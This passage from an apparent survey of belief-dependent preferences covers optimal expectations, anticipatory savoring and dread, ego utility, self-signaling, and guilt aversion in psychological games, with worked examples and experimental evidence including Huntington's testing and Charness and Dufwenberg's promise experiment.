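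An accurate belief can't be the best one here, because slight optimism adds more to the utility she expects than it takes from the utility she gets. Raising b from 0.70 to 0.71 adds about 0.0087 to the first and takes only about 0.0002 from the second. The loss is so small because her stake was already the best possible, and small changes near an optimum barely affect utility. Larger errors reduce the utility she gets much more, which eventually stops her optimism from growing. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern in a broad class of problems, and their model predicts larger biases where mistakes do less harm.

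On this account, if Ana has no decision to make, she should be certain that she will be well, because that certainty can't make any of her actions turn out worse.

People with the same tastes and the same evidence can end up with opposite beliefs. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, the true probability that a risky asset does well is 0.75. When its price settles, 78% of investors put the probability at 0.82 and buy, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against it. Neither belief is accurate, but both give the same well-being.

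Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people form these beliefs through an unconscious process that starts from optimism and reduces it when the stakes are high. A person who knew she had picked a belief for comfort would have reason to doubt it. Once people hold these beliefs, they update them by Bayes' rule and act on them consistently.

The model also depends on limits to what people can believe. They may misjudge probabilities, but they know what each action would yield in each state, and they can't believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. In Bushong's example of what would happen without these limits, Yugi could tell himself that a wonderful afterlife awaits anyone who manages his money sensibly, and he would both enjoy the hope and make good decisions. The conflict between comfort and accuracy therefore comes partly from assumptions about which false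 beliefs the mind can produce. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that reality may constrain beliefs in further ways and that the model could include a penalty for larger distortions.

### Paying for high hopes later

Gollier and Muermann (2009), in *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, object that investors in Brunnermeier and Parker's model take on too much risk. Many households own no shares at all, which is hard to reconcile with systematic optimism about investments. They also find it odd that a person with no decision to make would believe the best, and they propose that disappointment limits her hopes. An employee who gets a $5,000 bonus is happier if she expected nothing than if she expected $10,000.

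In their model, a person's utility from an outcome c also depends on her anticipated payoff y, the sure payoff that she regards, given her beliefs, as exactly as good as her uncertain prospect. A higher y makes any given outcome less satisfying. Her beliefs set y at the level that maximises

k · U(y, y) + Σ p(c) · U(c, y), summed over the outcomes c,

where k is the weight on anticipation and p gives the true probabilities. The first term is the pleasure of looking forward to y, and the second is her average satisfaction when the result arrives.

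Suppose that someone has a true 0.5 chance of being well, and let c be 1 if she is well and 0 if she is ill. In one form that Gollier and Muermann consider, her satisfaction depends on the outcome minus a fraction of the payoff y that she anticipated. Let that fraction be a half, and let U(c, y) = z − z²/2, where z = c − y/2. If k is the weight on savoring, the best anticipated payoff is y = (2k − 1)/(k + 1). She anticipates this payoff when she believes that her chance of being well is b = 2y/(1 + y).

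| Weight on anticipation, k | Anticipated payoff y | Believed chance of being well, b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Gollier and Muermann interpret k partly as the length of the wait, since a longer wait gives more time for savoring. As the result approaches, k falls, and the patient moves from optimism to an accurate belief and then to expecting the worst, although her true chance never changes. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, she would stay fully confident throughout because she never has a decision to make.

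Some evidence supports the decline. Gollier and Muermann cite experiments in which people lowered their expectations, sometimes to the point of pessimism, when they were about to receive feedback that concerned them personally. They also cite a study of recreational basketball players in which the more overconfident players enjoyed their results less on average. *When waiting makes sense*, by Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer (2025), extends Loewenstein's model to the same issue, examining how consumers' anticipation affects their evaluations afterwards.

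The two models also differ on the value of information. In Gollier and Muermann's, a person gains from learning the true odds even when she can't act on them, because she can then strike a better balance between savoring and disappointment. This result depends on her being free to choose her hopes whatever she learns. Even after a test shows that she will certainly be ill, she can still anticipate health, though she will be disappointed later. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people can't believe something they know is impossible, so a conclusive test can destroy a comforting belief. Their model therefore better fits someone who refuses a free and accurate test.

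### Evidence from shocks and pictures

In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread* (2006), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of volunteers waiting for electric shocks, then let them choose between shocks of different strengths and delays. Some preferred a stronger shock soon to a weaker one later. Discounting can't explain this, because someone who discounts future pain would choose the weaker, later shock. The result is good evidence that people dislike waiting for pain, apart from the pain itself. The volunteers knew what was coming, so the result isn't evidence of distorted beliefs.

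In brain scans of the people who dreaded shocks most, activity in areas that process pain rose faster during the wait. Berns and colleagues concluded that dread comes partly from attending to the expected sensation, and not only from fear. If so, distracting a patient might ease her dread without changing her belief.

People also differ widely in how they time unpleasant events. In a later set of five studies, most participants postponed losses of money or property. Some delayed pain, embarrassment or social rejection for as long as possible, while many wanted it over at once. A model that assigned everyone the same level of dread would fit few of them. Hardisty and Weber (2020), in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, attribute people's different time preferences for good and bad events to an asymmetry in anticipation. Waiting for something good can be frustrating as well as pleasant, so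 savoring is not simply the reverse of dread. That frustration would explain why people so often want treats immediately.

In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016), Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues let participants choose to find out early whether a reward was coming, although knowing could not change what they received. The longer the wait for the reward, the more strongly participants preferred to find out early.

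In a model by Iigaya and colleagues, surprising news intensifies the anticipation that follows it, in proportion to the prediction error, the difference between what a person expected and what she learns. After good news, she enjoys looking forward to the reward, and a longer delay gives her more time to do so. *The value of what's to come* (2020) reported brain activity consistent with this model. A region near the front of the brain tracked the value of anticipation, a region in the midbrain responded to news that enhanced it, and activity in the hippocampus linked the two.

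These experiments support the view that anticipation carries utility, and they suggest that this utility depends on how a belief came about as well as on the belief itself. They don't show that anyone held a mistaken belief. Dislike of uncertainty could also explain the choices, because someone who hated not knowing would value early news more when the wait was longer. The brain data make savoring more plausible but can't rule out this other explanation.

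Jan Engelmann and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs directly in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). Participants identified visual patterns, some of which meant that they might get an electric shock. They were less accurate at identifying those patterns, and the bias was larger when the patterns were more ambiguous. General nervousness doesn't easily explain this, since it should have made the harmless patterns harder to identify as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the prospect of pain shifts beliefs, and indirect evidence that dread is unpleasant enough to cause the shift.

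Paying participants more for correct answers did not significantly reduce their wishful thinking, although Brunnermeier and Parker's model implies that biases should shrink as mistakes become more expensive. The rewards may have been too small to outweigh the fear of a shock. Perception may also distort beliefs before a person can weigh the consequences of being wrong.

### Refusing a test for Huntington's disease

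Decisions about testing for Huntington's disease provide evidence where the stakes are much higher, since the disease reduces healthy life expectancy to about age 50. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) used new data on people at risk and found that testing was more common among those with a higher prior risk, but it reports that fewer than 10% of people at risk took the test before they had symptoms.

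The untested people also greatly underestimated their chances of having the disease, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012). They made decisions about children, saving and work as if they did not have it, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

Dread alone could explain why someone refuses the test, but not why she then plans for a long healthy life, because someone who accepted a substantial chance of falling ill would adjust her plans at least partway. The optimal expectations model explains both. Without a test, she can keep a hopeful belief and must act on it, while a bad result would end that belief. Acting on false hope is more harmful when the risk is higher, which may be why people at higher risk were more willing to find out. Oster and colleagues argue that the model can match their data quantitatively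 with reasonable parameter values, and that they can reject the standard model in which beliefs serve only to guide decisions.

Concerns about insurance could also explain why a person refuses the test. If she knows she carries the gene, she may have trouble buying cover or may have to lie about the gene. The anonymous testing that Bénabou and Tirole describe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an insurer can still ask what she knows. But these concerns wouldn't explain why she underestimates her risk. A motive to keep her spirits up for the sake of work or family is harder to rule out, because it could explain both the refusal and the optimism even if she gets no reward from the belief itself.

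The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2013 and a correction by Oster and colleagues in 2016, so anyone using its estimates should read both. The case for belief-dependent reward depends less on any one parameter than on the fact that people refused the test, reported low risks and made plans that fit those risks. People who cared only about outcomes would have little reason to do all three.

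## Ego utility and self-signaling

Many of the beliefs that matter to people are about themselves. *Ego utility* is utility from thinking well of oneself. Unlike savoring and dread, it doesn't require a future event. A woman can enjoy thinking that she sings well even if she never plans to perform. In *self-signaling*, a person chooses an act partly for what it shows them about their own character or ability.

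Ego utility is a reason to want a belief, and self-signaling is one way to get it. A singer who asks friends for their opinion and changes the subject once she has heard enough praise protects her ego utility without learning anything from her own conduct. For her to self-signal, she would have to be unsure of her own traits and infer them from what she does.

### When to stop asking for feedback

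Köszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, models someone who could keep a job in a record shop or open a shop of her own. Owning a shop takes more skill, and it pays better only if she has that skill. She can first collect as much free feedback on her ability as she likes. She then chooses between the safe and the ambitious option in each of two periods. Her utility is

m · u(F₁) + x₁ + m · u(F₂) + x₂,

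where x₁ and x₂ are her earnings, F₁ and F₂ are her beliefs about her ability in the two periods, and m is the weight she puts on her self-image. The ego term u is 1 if she believes that she is good enough for the ambitious option to pay, and 0 otherwise.

A simplified one-period version shows how this changes what she finds out. Suppose that 40 out of 100 singers are good enough to turn professional. Turning professional has a payoff of 1 for those who are good enough and −1 for the others, and staying amateur has a payoff of 0. A teacher praises all 40 good singers and half of the other 60, so 70 singers hear praise. Each of them has a 4/7 chance, about 0.57, of being good enough. A second, conclusive test is also free.

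Suppose m is 2 and a professional career would take years to reveal how good a singer is. If a praised singer stops here, she gets 2 from her self-image and expects to earn 0.14, for a total of 2.14. If she takes the second test, she has a 0.57 chance of getting 2 + 1 and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 1.71, so she stops. As a result, 70 singers think they should turn professional, although only 40 should.

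All the singers have reasoned soundly. The average probability they assign to being good enough is 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.4, which is correct. Köszegi also shows that a singer's decision to stop gives her no reason to distrust her belief, since she would have stopped after the same feedback whatever her true ability. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, by contrast, people misjudge the odds.

How she acts on her belief depends on what the ambitious option would reveal. If turning professional would quickly show how good she is, her expected utility from it is 2 × 0.57 + 0.14 = 1.29, while staying amateur leaves her self-image intact and gives her 2. She therefore stays amateur, even though she sincerely believes she would probably succeed. Köszegi calls this "rational hypocrisy". As the weight on self-image grows without limit, overconfidence increases and the chance that she tries the ambitious option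 falls to zero.

Disappointment can also lead people to try again when they expect to lose money. Suppose a singer has done badly and now gives herself a 0.45 chance of being good enough. Another attempt would lose her 0.1 on average, but if it settled the question, it would also give her a 0.45 chance of recovering a self-image worth 2, so she tries again. Köszegi suggests that a similar mixture of caution and excess could explain why many small investors never buy shares while those who do trade too much. Entering the market tests an investor's skill, but further trading reveals little more about it.

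Surveys that find most people rating themselves above average are weak evidence for any of this. In his lecture slides *Croyances Individuelles*, Bénabou (2017) points out that such figures can be consistent with unbiased reasoning, because researchers don't know what feedback people have had. If the teacher's opinion were the only feedback, 70 of the 100 singers would think themselves good enough even if none cared about her self-image. Better evidence comes from watching how people respond to feedback.

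### Acts as evidence about oneself

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model in which an act has two kinds of utility. *Outcome utility* comes from what the act causes. *Diagnostic utility* is the pleasure or pain of what the act reveals about the person who does it. An act a by a person with trait t gives her

V(a, t) = u(a, t) + d · Σ Pr(t′ | a) · v(t′), summed over the traits t′ she might have.

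Here u is the outcome utility, v(t′) measures how much she would like to have trait t′, and d is the weight on diagnostic utility. Pr(t′ | a) is the probability she gives to having trait t′ after seeing what she did.

The self-signaling model seems to require a person's trait to guide her choice without her knowing what the trait is. In *Willpower and personal rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) base a similar theory on imperfect memory for motives and feelings. A woman who helped a stranger last year may remember helping but not how much she wanted to, so she infers her motives from the act.

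Suppose half of all people are generous, and a potential donor doesn't know whether she is one of them. Being certain that she is generous would be worth 8 to her, and her diagnostic utility is 8 times the probability she assigns to being generous. A charity would use her gift to provide a meal. Generous people value the meal at 12 and ungenerous people value it at 5, in the same units as the price of the gift.

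| | Generous donor | Ungenerous donor |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the meal to her | 12 | 5 |
| Outcome utility if the gift costs 14 | −2 | −9 |
| Outcome utility if the gift costs 10 | 2 | −5 |

At a price of 14, nobody would give for the sake of the meal alone, because giving would leave a generous woman with −2 and an ungenerous woman with −9. But if only generous people give, each woman can tell from her own choice whether she is generous, and believing that she is generous is worth 8 to her. A generous woman then gets −2 + 8 = 6 from giving and 0 from refusing, so she gives. An ungenerous woman would get −9 + 8 = −1 from giving, so she refuses. The generous woman gives partly to learn, correctly, that she is generous.

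At a price of 10, even an ungenerous woman would give if she took her own gift as proof of generosity, because she would get −5 + 8 = 3. Everyone would then give and feel certain of being generous, although half would be wrong.

### How to fool oneself

Someone who knows why she gave ought to discount the gift as evidence. When people do this in the example with a price of 10, all generous people and 60% of ungenerous people give. A donor then has a 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 chance of being generous, which is worth 5 to her in diagnostic utility. This offsets the 5 that an ungenerous donor loses on the outcome, so an ungenerous person is indifferent between giving and refusing.

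Discounting therefore reduces self-deception without ending it. It also makes generous people less sure of their generosity, which they would have been certain of if nobody had faked it. Self-signaling has produced more meals for the charity, but people's average belief in their own generosity is still 0.5, since 80% of them have a belief of 0.625 and the rest have a belief of 0.

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole explain how a person can deceive herself by influencing what she will later remember. When she receives bad news, she can make herself less likely to remember it, for example by dwelling on praise or avoiding reminders. Later, she knows that her memory is selective, but not what she has forgotten. Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can deceive herself on purpose, since she would have to know the truth in order to hide it. In this account,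 she knows the truth when she hides it but may not remember it later.

In their model, a person receives bad news about her ability with probability 1 − q and no news with probability q. Having no news is a good sign. She remembers bad news with probability λ and never invents any. If she later remembers no bad news, the probability that there was none is

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

Suppose that 40 out of 100 people have a 0.8 chance of succeeding at a project, and the other 60 have a 0.3 chance. Only the 60 receive bad news. If the probability of remembering it, λ, is 0.25, then 15 of them remember it and 45 forget it. That leaves 85 people with no memory of bad news, and the probability that any one of them never received any, r, is 40/85, or about 0.47. Each of the 85 therefore estimates her own chance of success at 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.3, or about 0.54. The true average is 0.5, so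 85 of the 100 people think they are better than average. The 45 who forgot bad news overestimate their chances by about 0.24, while the 40 who never received any underestimate theirs by about 0.26.

Bénabou and Tirole compare the able person who can't trust her own good record to a ruler whose courtiers are afraid to bring him bad news. They also consider people who only partly allow for their own forgetting. Each of the 85 would estimate 0.62 if she counted only half of the forgotten bad news, and 0.8 if she ignored her forgetting.

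Such forgetting does not require ego utility. Bénabou and Tirole focus on a practical motive, that confidence keeps a person working when she would otherwise give up too soon. They show that the model also works if she simply enjoys thinking well of herself.

Bénabou and Tirole's model can also have more than one stable outcome for the same person. If she habitually suppresses bad news, she learns to distrust her good memories, so suppressing more is less likely to make her overconfident. If she is habitually honest with herself, she trusts her good memories, and hiding bad news could lead her to make serious mistakes. A friend who remembers awkward facts for her may help her move from denial to honesty. But in the model, denial can leave her better off on average when her tasks are very hard and her willpower is weak.

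### Experiments on acts chosen for what they reveal

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested self-signaling in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984). They asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear. After some exercise, the students heard that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with a longer life. Half heard that people with the healthier heart tolerate cold water better after exercise, and half heard that they tolerate it worse. The students then repeated the cold-water test.

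Although holding an arm in water can't change a person's heart, 27 of the 38 students changed how long they did it in the direction that suggested a healthy one. Only nine admitted trying to do so, and just two of those nine concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with most of the others. This is what one would expect if people discount an act as evidence about themselves when they know they chose it for what it would signal. However, suggestion might explain part of the shift, since students who already assumed that their hearts were healthy might have found the water more or less painful because they expected to.

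Vague information seems to make this kind of self-deception easier. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen as fast as they could. Some heard that speed indicated above-average intelligence, and others that it indicated below-average intelligence. Their performance showed self-deception only when they received feedback in vague terms instead of exact values. Exact feedback may make it harder to mistake deliberate effort for a sign of ability.

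People can also protect their self-image by not finding out the consequences of their actions. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked participants to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. Of 19 people, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, 32 people knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. They could click a button to reveal the stranger's payoffs free of charge, but 44% did not. Among those whose hidden payoffs matched the original choice, only 38% chose the equal split.

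Anyone who cared only about outcomes and wanted the stranger to do well would have clicked. The samples were small, but later work supports the result. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind. They found that 40% of participants avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

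Some people may avoid the information because they don't care enough to click, or because they want to look good to the experimenter. Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele address both explanations in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2017). In their model, a selfish choice made in ignorance reveals less about a person than the same choice made knowingly, because she can still believe she would have been generous had she known. They derived predictions that neither a concern for outcomes alone nor a concern for other people's opinions would explain, and their experiments broadly supported these predictions.

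### How people respond to feedback about themselves

If people value a high opinion of themselves, they might accept good news more readily than bad. David Eil and Justin Rao ranked participants by intelligence or physical attractiveness. In each of two rounds, participants learned whether they ranked above or below someone chosen at random, then restated their beliefs about their own rank. According to Bénabou, participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but responded too little to bad news. This asymmetry did not appear in a control condition where a random number determined the rank.

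Markus Möbius and colleagues gave people an intelligence test and asked them only how likely they were to have scored in the top half, which makes the Bayesian answer easier to calculate. Participants underreacted to both good and bad news, but significantly less to good news.

Eil and Rao's results are harder to reconcile with Köszegi's model. Their participants paid to learn their true rank when they were optimistic about it and paid to avoid learning it when they were pessimistic. Köszegi's singer instead seeks more feedback when she thinks poorly of her ability and stops when she is satisfied. Both patterns suggest that people care about the belief itself, but they imply different reward curves.

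Other researchers have not found the asymmetry. Alexander Coutts's *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019) compared how people updated their beliefs about their own performance, money and neutral facts, and found that whether the news was welcome made no difference. Christoph Drobner's *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2022) offers a possible reason for the conflicting results. Participants gave more weight to good news about an intelligence test when they did not expect to learn their true result, and treated good and bad news alike when they expected to learn it. People may flatter themselves less if they expect to be corrected soon.

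Tests that measure beliefs within minutes may also miss the effect of forgetting. Florian Zimmermann tested for this effect in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). Participants took an intelligence test and learned how they compared with three members of their group. Good and bad feedback both changed their beliefs at first. A month later, the effect of good feedback remained but the effect of bad feedback had largely faded, and participants remembered bad feedback less accurately. Rewards for accuracy reduced the bias, so some of the bad feedback was probably still in memory. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea that people can make unwelcome facts harder to recall without erasing them.

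A field study found a similar bias with much more at stake. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) describes work by David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets with 239 store managers, who competed every quarter for bonuses of up to 150% of base salary. Although the researchers paid for accurate answers, 68% of the managers remembered a better rank than they had achieved in a recent quarter. Random errors alone would not explain this, because managers near the top would then remember worse ranks about as often as those near the bottom remembered better ones. Managers with more flattering memories also made more optimistic predictions.

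Michael Thaler used uninformative messages to remove differences in prior information. Participants guessed a number, such as their rank on a test, choosing it so that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below it. They then received a message saying whether the answer was above or below their guess, which was equally likely to come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. They should therefore have found the message equally believable whatever it said. Bénabou reports that men, but not women, put more trust in messages saying they had performed better than they guessed.

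Some inflated self-assessments may be preparation for persuading others. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran an experiment with 288 people. Participants who knew they would face a mock job interview were about 50% more confident in their test results than those who didn't. More confident participants did better with employers who had no training in spotting lies. Since the interview changed only how useful confidence was, the extra confidence is not evidence of ego utility.

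The case for ego utility is strongest where people pay to avoid feedback or discount bad news they have no use for. The evidence on how people update their beliefs immediately after feedback is mixed. The evidence on biased memory is more consistent, but it does not show whether people forget for comfort or for motivation.

### When a helper does the deed

A person may want to do something for its effect, for what it shows about her, or both. Suppose a value learner sees a generous woman buy the meal for 14. If it assumes that she cares only about outcomes, it will infer that the meal is worth at least 14 to her, although she values the outcome at only 12. It might then arrange another gift from her account to save her the trouble.

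A generous woman who has not yet had the chance to give puts her chance of being generous at 0.5. If she gives, she loses 2 on the outcome and gets 8 from knowing that she is generous, for a total of 6. If a helper makes the gift in her name before she can choose, the charity gets the same meal and she still loses 2, but she learns nothing about herself. Her belief stays at 0.5, which gives her 4, so her total is 2. She would have got 4 if the helper had done nothing and nobody had asked her to give.

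An ungenerous woman, by contrast, would be better off if nobody asked, because if she has to choose, she refuses and learns that she is ungenerous, and her diagnostic utility falls from 4 to 0. Removing the choice deprives generous people of proof that they are generous, but it also spares ungenerous people from learning that they aren't. Average self-image stays the same because the example has equal numbers of both kinds of people and a reward that is linear in belief. A helper who can't tell whether a person is generous therefore can't assume that she wants to do the deed herself. People who decline to click a button that would reveal a stranger's payoff may be glad to avoid the test.

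Help can also weaken self-control. A dieter who leaves a cake untouched has some evidence of her willpower, but she learns nothing about it if a helper has locked the cake away. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of personal rules, people keep their resolutions partly to protect their reputation with themselves, and those who have faced more external constraints can achieve less self-control. If a helper enforced the dieter's diet for a year, she might therefore be less able to keep to it afterwards.

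## Guilt and other payoffs that depend on others' beliefs

A person can also care about what someone else believes. A passenger may tip a taxi driver she will never see again because she thinks he expects it and she doesn't want to let him down. Her reward then depends on his belief. She can't observe that belief, so she has to rely on a *second-order belief*, a belief about another person's belief.

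Economists study such cases as *psychological games*, in which payoffs depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions. In an ordinary game, payoffs depend only on the players' actions and chance.

### Games with beliefs in the payoffs

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) quotes their opening example, in which a woman can send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever he thinks is less likely. If he thinks she will send flowers with probability b, we can set her payoff at 1 − b for flowers and b for chocolates.

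In the equilibrium that Geanakoplos and his co-authors defined, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and all beliefs are correct, including beliefs about beliefs. If the woman were certain to send flowers, the man would expect flowers, she would know this, and she would prefer to send chocolates. The same problem would arise if she were certain to send chocolates. In the only equilibrium, she picks at random with equal chances and he gives each gift a probability of 0.5. In an ordinary finite game where only one player has a choice, that player always has a best option she can choose with certainty, so no fixed payoffs for the two gifts could make picking at random the only equilibrium.

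The 1989 framework allowed payoffs to depend only on beliefs that players hold before the game starts. In 2009, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg extended it to beliefs that change during play, such as the opinion an onlooker forms of a player after seeing what she did. They also let a player's payoff depend on another player's actual beliefs, even if she can only guess at them. Her payoff could depend on her own plans too, since losing feels worse to someone who planned on winning.

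They also analysed games without assuming that beliefs are correct. Strangers who play only once have little chance to learn what each other expects. In *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) call it "very questionable" to assume that players guess each other's decision rules correctly. They separate a player's plan from her behaviour, so that other players can conclude that she acted by mistake.

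### The guilt formula

*Guilt aversion* is a dislike of giving others less than one thinks they expected. In its simplest form, the utility of a player B who affects another player A is

U = m_B − θ · max(e_A − m_A, 0),

where m_A and m_B are the amounts of money that A and B receive, and e_A is the amount that A expected. The number θ (theta) measures how much B suffers for each dollar by which A falls short. Some experiments try to measure θ, as Battigalli (2025) notes in *Trust and Guilt Aversion*, a set of lecture slides.

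Suppose the taxi passenger has $20, θ is 2, and she thinks the driver expects $3. Her payoff is 20 − 6 = 14 if she tips nothing, 17 if she tips $3 and 15 if she tips $5, so she tips what she thinks he expects. If θ were below 1, guilt over each dollar of shortfall would lower her payoff by less than the dollar she kept, and she would tip nothing.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) applies the idea to a trust game between two strangers. Player A can stay out, and each player gets $5, or she can enter. If she enters and player B keeps the money, he gets $14 and she gets nothing. If B cooperates, he gets $10, and a die roll gives A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, an average of $10. The calculations below treat her $10 as certain, so B feels no guilt about an unlucky roll.

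Let q be B's estimate of the probability A assigned to his cooperating. He then thinks she expected 10q dollars from entering. Keeping the money gives him 14 − θ · 10q, and cooperating gives him 10. If θ is 1, he cooperates only if q is above 0.4, and if θ is 2, q only has to be above 0.2. If θ is below 0.4, he always keeps the money, because even if he thinks she was certain he would cooperate, guilt lowers his payoff by less than the $4 he gains.

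With θ at 1, the game has several equilibria:

- A is sure that B will cooperate, so she enters. Keeping the money would give B 14 − 10 = 4, so he cooperates, and each gets $10.
- A is sure that B would keep the money, so she stays out and each gets $5. If she did enter, he could keep the money without guilt, so her belief is correct.
- A gives cooperation a probability of 0.4, which leaves B indifferent, and he would cooperate 40% of the time. Entering is worth only $4 to her on average, so she stays out.

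The players' tastes and the sums of money are the same in all three. An observer who knew both would still need to know what A expects in order to predict what B will do.

A's decision to enter is also evidence about her expectations. If she cares only about money, she gives up a sure $5 only if she thinks q is at least 0.5. B can work this out, and if θ is above 0.8, he prefers to cooperate. If A expects him to reason this way, she enters. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use this argument to show that guilt can produce a single prediction. The argument requires each player to trust the other's reasoning.

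### Relieving guilt by lowering expectations

The guilt term depends only on the gap between what A expected and what she got. B can close that gap by giving her more money or by getting her to expect less. To compare the two, suppose that A cannot stay out and that θ is 1.

| Probability A gives to cooperation | B's best choice | B's utility | A's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Cooperate | 10 | $10 |
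| 0.6 | Cooperate | 10 | $10 |
| 0.2 | Keep the money | 12 | $0 |
| 0 | Keep the money | 14 | $0 |

If B can persuade A before he acts that he will probably keep the money, he gains up to 4 and she loses $10. With θ at 0.3, he would keep the money anyway, but lowering her expectations from certainty to zero would remove his guilt and raise his utility from 11 to 14. She would get nothing either way. A helper could therefore raise B's utility by persuading A to expect less.

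People may also do this by keeping quiet. Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote an example by Carsten Nielsen and Alexander Sebald in which Bob is planning a birthday party and Ann has an exam the next morning. She could take the exam two weeks later, and if Bob knew this, she would feel guilty about missing his party. If he doesn't know, he accepts the exam as a good excuse and does not expect her to come. Ann therefore has a reason not to tell him about the later date.

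The simple formula probably overstates how much others' expectations influence people. If the taxi driver expected all $20, the passenger might think him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. In experiments with reasonable and unreasonable expectations, people gave more as the recipient expected more, up to a point, and then gave less.

### The experiment on promises

If guilt depends on expectations, a promise can work without outside enforcement. B's promise to cooperate raises A's expectations, and B knows this, so he would feel guiltier if he didn't cooperate. If the players cared only about money, the promise would make no difference.

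Charness and Dufwenberg tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In some sessions, B could write A any message before she decided whether to enter. In others, A could write to B, and in the rest, neither could write. B chose without knowing whether A had entered, and his choice counted only if she had. The experimenters then asked the A players to guess what share of B players had cooperated, and asked the B players to guess the average answer from the A players who had entered. A guess within five percentage points earned $5.

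| A's payoff from staying out | Messages | A entered | B cooperated | Average guess by B players who cooperated | Average guess by B players who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | None | 56% | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| $5 | From B | 74% | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| $5 | From A | 67% | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| $7 | None | 23% | 25% | 69% | 42% |
| $7 | From B | 47% | 49% | 67% | 37% |

Each of the five versions had 42 to 49 pairs of players. Messages from B raised both trust and cooperation, while messages from A made little difference. In every version, the B players who cooperated thought A expected more of them, as guilt aversion predicts.

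Promises mattered most. When B could write, 79% of the 48 B players who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who made no promise. But those who promised guessed only about 8 percentage points higher than those who didn't. This difference in beliefs is small compared with the 46-point difference in behaviour, which suggests that promises also work in some other way.

Charness and Dufwenberg considered a fixed dislike of lying as an alternative explanation. They compared B players who could write messages with B players who could only receive them. At a given level of second-order belief, the two groups were about equally likely to cooperate. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), they let B send only a ready-made promise or nothing. Players behaved much as they did without messages, which mainly supported guilt aversion, though the results also gave some support to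 a dislike of lying. A promise in someone's own words may be more believable than a ready-made one.

Players might also keep promises to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this with a double-blind procedure and found results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

The results fit less well with the idea that B infers what A expects from her decision to enter. Entering should suggest more confidence when it costs A $7 than when it costs her $5, yet B players cooperated less often when it cost $7. In another trust game, by contrast, Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith had found that players were more likely to reward trust if the other player had given up an attractive alternative.

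### Whether expectations cause generosity

The correlation between beliefs and cooperation could also arise if behaviour shapes beliefs. Suppose B cooperates because he is kind. If he assumes that most people are like him and that A knows this, he will also think that A expects cooperation. This tendency to think that others are like oneself, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, would produce the correlation even if B didn't care what A expected.

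In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007, journal version 2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling players what the other person actually believed. In one experiment, 84 students in Stockholm, acting as dictators, each divided 120 kronor (about $15) between themselves and a stranger. The strangers had first guessed how much dictators would give on average, and each dictator saw his own partner's guess. The strangers didn't know the dictators would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

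On average, the strangers expected 32% of the money and received 24%. The correlation between a stranger's guess and the dictator's gift was −0.075, not significantly different from zero. Ellingsen and colleagues also found correlations close to zero in two trust games, one of them almost identical to Charness and Dufwenberg's. With a sample of 84 pairs, the result can't exclude a weak positive correlation of around 0.1, but it is hard to reconcile with strong guilt aversion in most people.

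Battigalli and Dufwenberg object that the dictators knew the experimenters had withheld information from the strangers. The dictators may have wondered what the experimenters were withholding from them, and this could have changed their behaviour.

Another reply is that the average hides opposite reactions. Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner (2015) proposed that some people enjoy exceeding others' expectations. Suppose a dictator can give either 20 or 40 kronor. A dictator who suffers 1.5 for every krona of shortfall gives whichever amount the recipient expects. If he instead gains 1.5 for every krona of pleasant surprise, he gives 40 to a recipient who expects 20, because the surprise is worth 30 and costs 20, but only 20 to a recipient who expects 40. If the two types are equally common, the average gift is 30 kronor in both cases, although every dictator responds to expectations.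 Khalmetski and his co-authors found both patterns in their dictator experiments and concluded that these can obscure each other in the aggregate.

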